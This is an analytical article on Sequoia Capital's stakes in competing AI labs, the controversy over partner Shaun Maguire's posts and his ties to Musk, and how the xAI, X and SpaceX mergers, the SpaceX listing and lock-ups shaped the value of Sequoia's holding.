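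Leading a round is also harder to call passive than joining one. If Sequoia still had information rights in OpenAI, its investment in Anthropic was more likely to endanger them than its investment in xAI. Neither company has said whether Sequoia lost any of those rights.

The best case for owning several labs is that each stake is small and nobody knows which lab will earn the most. All the investors in Anthropic's $65 billion round together bought less than 7% of the company, so even a lead investor received a small share and presumably little control. The old norm against backing competitors suited firms that owned a fifth of a start-up and sat on its board. Sequoia's position in the largest AI labs is closer to that of a fund manager such as Fidelity, which has invested in both xAI and Anthropic without causing much surprise. More than one lab may succeed, and missing a very large winner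 costs a venture fund far more than backing a loser.

Exclusivity also has a drawback for the labs. If every investor had to choose one lab, new competitors would find it harder to raise money, which was Musk's complaint about OpenAI. Competing labs also do business with each other. The same Anthropic announcement mentions an agreement with SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, for computing capacity at xAI's Colossus data centres.

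The best case against backing rival companies is that it weakens founders' trust. A founder who knows that her investor also backs her main rival has good reason to share less, and the investor would find it difficult to prove that nothing leaked. Venture firms also offer their help as a reason to take their money, but a firm can't recommend the same engineer or large customer exclusively to three labs. A firm that led a rival's funding round has taken a more active part in that rival's success than one that bought a few shares. When two of its companies go to court, as OpenAI and xAI did, the firm has money on both sides, and one company may win at the other's expense.

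For companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, the case for owning stakes in several is probably stronger than the case against, as long as the investor stays off their boards and away from their confidential plans. Sequoia could address most of the objection by giving up information rights in every lab it backs. But it would then have less to offer them besides money, which they can get from many other investors.

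## Sequoia's partners, Musk and the SpaceX merger, 2025 and 2026

Shaun Maguire became the Sequoia partner most publicly associated with its investments in Musk's companies. Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia Partner Maguire’s Posts on Mamdani Spark Founder Petition* (2025) describes him as an avid poster on X, "best known for his investments in SpaceX and xAI". His friendship with Musk and his political posts drew attention to Sequoia. Two mergers turned Sequoia's xAI shares into SpaceX shares.

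### The "Musk Whisperer"

The nickname comes from the headline of Margaux MacColl's profile of Maguire in The Information. Newcomer had repeated it by May 2024. The profile presents Maguire as crucial to Sequoia but controversial for his staunch support of Israel and his relationship with Musk. It opens on 17 October 2023, ten days after Hamas attacked Israel, when several technology executives told Botha to fire Maguire.

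Botha did not fire Maguire, who had been defending Israel on X, often several times a day. Maguire had just called the New York Times' coverage "shameful" because the paper had relied on Hamas sources for a headline about an explosion at a Gaza hospital.

Holmes, in *Why Sequoia's Shaun Maguire is Betting on a Year-Old AI Video Startup*, credits the friendship with Musk with helping Sequoia get into highly sought-after deals. The friendship can't explain Sequoia's first investment in SpaceX, in 2019, when the company was looking for far more money than Sequoia offered. Maguire told Sourcery in January 2026 that for about two years "you could buy a lot of shares" in SpaceX because other investors didn't understand it. He said shares have been hard to find since Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, reached about $1 billion in annual revenue.

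Access therefore mattered more in later deals, including xAI's Series B. But Musk offered that round first to the backers of his other companies, and Sequoia already owned shares in X and SpaceX, so it would probably have been invited even if Maguire and Musk had barely known each other. Their friendship may have had more influence on the size of Sequoia's allocation, or on its willingness to invest.

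Maguire told Sourcery that Musk gets only about 10% of the appreciation he deserves and that SpaceX is "the greatest company of all time". He also argued for xAI on the grounds that Musk is "the best in the world at atoms", meaning at building physical things, and that he expects this to be decisive in the AI race. xAI built its Memphis data centre quickly, which supports his view of Musk's ability to build. But Maguire was speaking more than a year and a half after Sequoia first invested in xAI, so his argument may not have been the firm's reason for investing.

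### The protest over Maguire's remarks on Mamdani

On 4 July 2025 Maguire posted that Zohran Mamdani, who had won the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, "comes from a culture that lies about everything". Maguire added that Mamdani considered it a virtue to lie if it advanced "his Islamist agenda".

Start-up founders answered with an open letter to Sequoia. It called the post a "deliberate, inflammatory attack", according to 99.7 WTN's *Tech Founders Demand Sequoia Capital Denounce Partner’s Mamdani Remarks*, and demanded an apology and disciplinary action. By 7 July more than 520 people had signed. Two days later CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, counted more than 1,100 signatures but could not verify them.

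Many of the best-known signatories ran companies in the Middle East. Semafor's *Tech titans rebuke Sequoia partner for ‘anti-Muslim rhetoric’* (2025) lists leaders from the ride-hailing company Careem, the payments companies Tabby and Tamara, and the online retailers Souq, noon and Mumzworld. Al-Falih, a founder whose company Sequoia had backed, called the post "part of a broader pattern of Islamophobic rhetoric", according to Mindset Online's *Shaun Maguire’s Islamist Remarks Spark Tech Debate*.

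Maguire responded with a video. "Islamism is a political ideology like Communism," he said. "It's not a race or religion." This addressed objections to the word "Islamist", but was a weaker reply to objections to the rest of the post, which accused a whole culture of lying.

His supporters circulated their own letter, which more than 355 founders, investors and technology workers signed. They wrote that "his words were not hate speech" and described the calls to punish him as "ideological mobbing disguised as a moral virtue". They also said they knew him personally and that he had helped founders of many faiths and political beliefs.

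Sequoia kept Maguire as a partner. Its chief operating officer resigned over Maguire's posts, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward* (Garfinkle, 2025).

### Lin and Grady replace Botha

In early November 2025 Sequoia announced that Botha would hand over leadership to Alfred Lin and Pat Grady, the partners behind its OpenAI investment. Garfinkle says Botha led for nearly a decade, while Newcomer, Dotan and Renbarger (2025) count about three years as sole leader. Both can be right, because Botha ran the American business before he took charge of the whole firm.

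Clark reported that the partners, including Botha, made the decision unanimously. People familiar with the matter told her that some partners had worried about Botha's leadership, and that Lin and Grady planned to focus more on AI and make the firm look less politically partisan. Newcomer and colleagues thought it made "a ton of sense" to put the two in charge, and were surprised only by how soon Botha had left.

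Maguire remained involved in dealmaking as Sequoia sought a less partisan image. When the firm later courted the AI chip company Etched, one of Etched's founders visited Maguire's home in Los Angeles, The Information reported in an article on Sequoia's new leadership.

### From xAI shares to SpaceX shares

xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 combined the shareholders of both companies. The agreed prices, $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X, determined how they divided the result. xAI's existing investors received 80/113 of the combined company, or about 71%, and X's investors received the other 29%.

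Sequoia owned shares in both companies. It had paid $800 million for about 2.6% of X's equity, a stake worth roughly $850 million at the merger price if Sequoia had kept all its shares and X had issued few new ones. The investment had looked poor a year earlier, but Sequoia had now recovered its money on paper, at prices agreed between two of Musk's own companies.

SpaceX agreed to buy xAI on 31 January 2026 and completed the purchase two days later. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). xAI's shareholders therefore received a fifth of a company worth $1.25 trillion.

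Suppose an investor owned 1% of xAI, worth $800 million, just before xAI bought X. The first merger reduced the stake to 0.71%, but it was still worth $800 million because the combined company was worth $113 billion. The second merger turned the 0.71% of xAI into 0.14% of SpaceX, worth nearly $1.8 billion. The investor's gain came from the rise in xAI's valuation between the two mergers, from $113 billion to $250 billion.

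This example leaves out the shares that xAI sold to other investors between the mergers. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) lists about 3.19 billion xAI shares outstanding at the end of January 2026. About 13% of them came from the Series D and Series E rounds. With those shares included, the investor would have owned about 0.61% of xAI, which would have become 0.12% of SpaceX, worth about $1.5 billion.

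Under the agreement, each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SpaceX valued its shares at $526.59, which made an xAI share worth $75.46. A February report in Fortune (2026) mistakenly gives $526.59 as the price of an xAI share.

In May 2026 SpaceX split each of its shares into five. This reduced the value of a share to about $105.32, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026), but did not change the value of anyone's holding. An investor with 1,000 xAI shares received 143.3 SpaceX shares in February and had 716.5 after the split.

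xAI's staff could choose to take $75.46 a share in cash. Outside investors such as Sequoia did not have that choice and received SpaceX stock, though any who objected to the merger could demand the fair value of their shares in cash under Nevada law. The two companies structured the exchange as a reorganisation for US tax purposes, which generally lets investors postpone tax until they sell.

It is harder to judge whether xAI was worth $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies again, and xAI's board had only one director. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 its AI business had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion and its satellite internet business had an operating profit of about $1.2 billion. But investors had just paid $20 billion for new xAI shares in the Series E,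 so the company could raise money at a high valuation.

An inflated price for xAI would have benefited investors who held shares only in xAI, at the expense of those who held shares only in SpaceX. Sequoia held shares in both. An investor with the same percentage of each company would have ended up with the same stake in the merged company whatever the exchange ratio. Sequoia probably owned a somewhat larger percentage of SpaceX than of xAI, so a high price for xAI may have cost it a little.

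### The value of Sequoia's holding

SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June 2026. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX sets terms for record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) describes a plan to sell 555.6 million shares at $135 each, which valued the company at about $1.7 trillion. The banks running the sale could also buy more shares. SpaceX ultimately sold 638.9 million, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Can't Sell SpaceX Stock Until June 2027*, and raised about $86 billion. All the shares were new, so the money went to SpaceX and none went to Sequoia.

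Published estimates of Sequoia's stake in SpaceX vary widely. In January 2026 Maguire told Sourcery that Sequoia's $1.2 billion investment was worth about $12 billion. He was using an $800 billion valuation, which implies a stake of about 1.5% before the xAI merger. In June PE Insights also put the stake at about 1.5%, but valued it at more than $20 billion against a cost of roughly $2 billion. The Huxiu article on Sequoia's early doubts about SpaceX has $29 billion in its headline. Malik (2026) estimated 2% to 3%, worth $44 billion to $53 billion.

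SpaceX's rising value explains most of the increase from $12 billion to more than $20 billion. The merger raised SpaceX's valuation from $800 billion to $1 trillion, which lifted Maguire's $12 billion to $15 billion. The share price then rose by 28%, from $105.32 after the split to $135 in the offering, which brought the same shares to about $19 billion. The rest could have come from the shares that Sequoia received for X and xAI.

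The following table gives rough estimates of each part.

| What Sequoia originally bought | Cost | Value at the February 2026 merger | Value at the $135 offering price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX shares | $1.2 billion | $15 billion | $19 billion |
| X shares | $800 million | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| xAI Series B shares, per $100 million invested | $100 million | $560–740 million | $720–940 million |
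| xAI Series C shares, per $100 million invested | $100 million | $310–350 million | $390–450 million |

The estimates assume that Sequoia sold nothing. The xAI rows show ranges because there are two ways to calculate them. One method uses the merger agreement, which lists about 585 million Series B shares. If investors paid $6 billion for all of them, each share cost about $10.26. The merger valued each share at $75.46, more than seven times as much. The other method starts from the percentage of xAI that $100 million bought in each round and reduces it for every later share issue. It gives a lower value, perhaps because xAI issued some of the Series B shares on other terms, or because the reported valuations counted its shares differently.

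The size of Sequoia's Series B investment is undisclosed, but its X stake may have entitled it to buy at least $200 million of shares. If it invested $200 million, those shares were worth about $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion at the offering price. That would be an excellent return, but the shares were worth less than a tenth as much as Sequoia's original SpaceX shares.

PE Insights' figures almost certainly include the shares that Sequoia received for X, because the cost includes its investment in X. They probably include the xAI shares too, because after the merger these were ordinary SpaceX shares and a source adding up the holding would have had little reason to leave them out. The investment in X and Maguire's figure for SpaceX already add up to the full $2 billion cost, but the numbers are rounded and Fortune's source put the total higher, so the cost could include a few hundred million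 dollars for xAI.

The $29 billion figure may reflect a higher share price after trading began. Business Today (2026) reported on 17 June that Google's stake of about 6% was worth around $132 billion, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion for SpaceX. At that valuation, $29 billion is 1.3% of the company, close to the share implied by the estimates in the table.

Malik's estimate is probably too high. He used the $135 offering price, at which 2% of SpaceX was worth about $35 billion, not $44 billion. A 3% stake would also have been more than 5% of the company's Class A shares, the kind that ordinary investors hold. A table in SpaceX's June filing lists shareholders above that threshold, but not Sequoia. The table also omits Google, so Sequoia's absence is not conclusive. Valor's shares are listed, fund by fund, because its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

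### When Sequoia can sell

Investors who owned SpaceX shares before the offering agreed not to sell them for a set period, known as a lock-up. Most companies use a single 180-day lock-up, but SpaceX divided its shareholders into groups with different schedules, and Musk has to wait 366 days.

Shareholders in the 180-day group could sell up to 20% of their shares after SpaceX published its second-quarter results in August 2026. They could sell another 35% in five steps between August and October, and 28% after the third-quarter results. The remaining restrictions on this group are due to end on 8 December 2026.

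Several other shareholders agreed to a longer lock-up on some of their shares. They can start selling those shares only after SpaceX publishes its results for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the last restrictions end after the results for the second quarter of 2027. SpaceX's filing does not name these shareholders. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), the earlier dates apply to people other than Musk and large investors, which suggests that at least some of Sequoia's shares are under the longer lock-up.

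The lock-up allows a venture firm to pass shares on to the investors in its funds, as long as the recipients pay nothing and accept the same restrictions. Sequoia could therefore distribute SpaceX stock before the firm itself is free to sell, and let its investors decide when to sell.

The June estimates may also be out of date. By August, SpaceX's share price had fallen so far that Musk was no longer a trillionaire, according to The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*, which warned that the end of the lock-ups could make trading even more volatile. A $10 fall in the share price cuts the value of Sequoia's holding by well over $1 billion, which is probably more than the firm ever invested in xAI.
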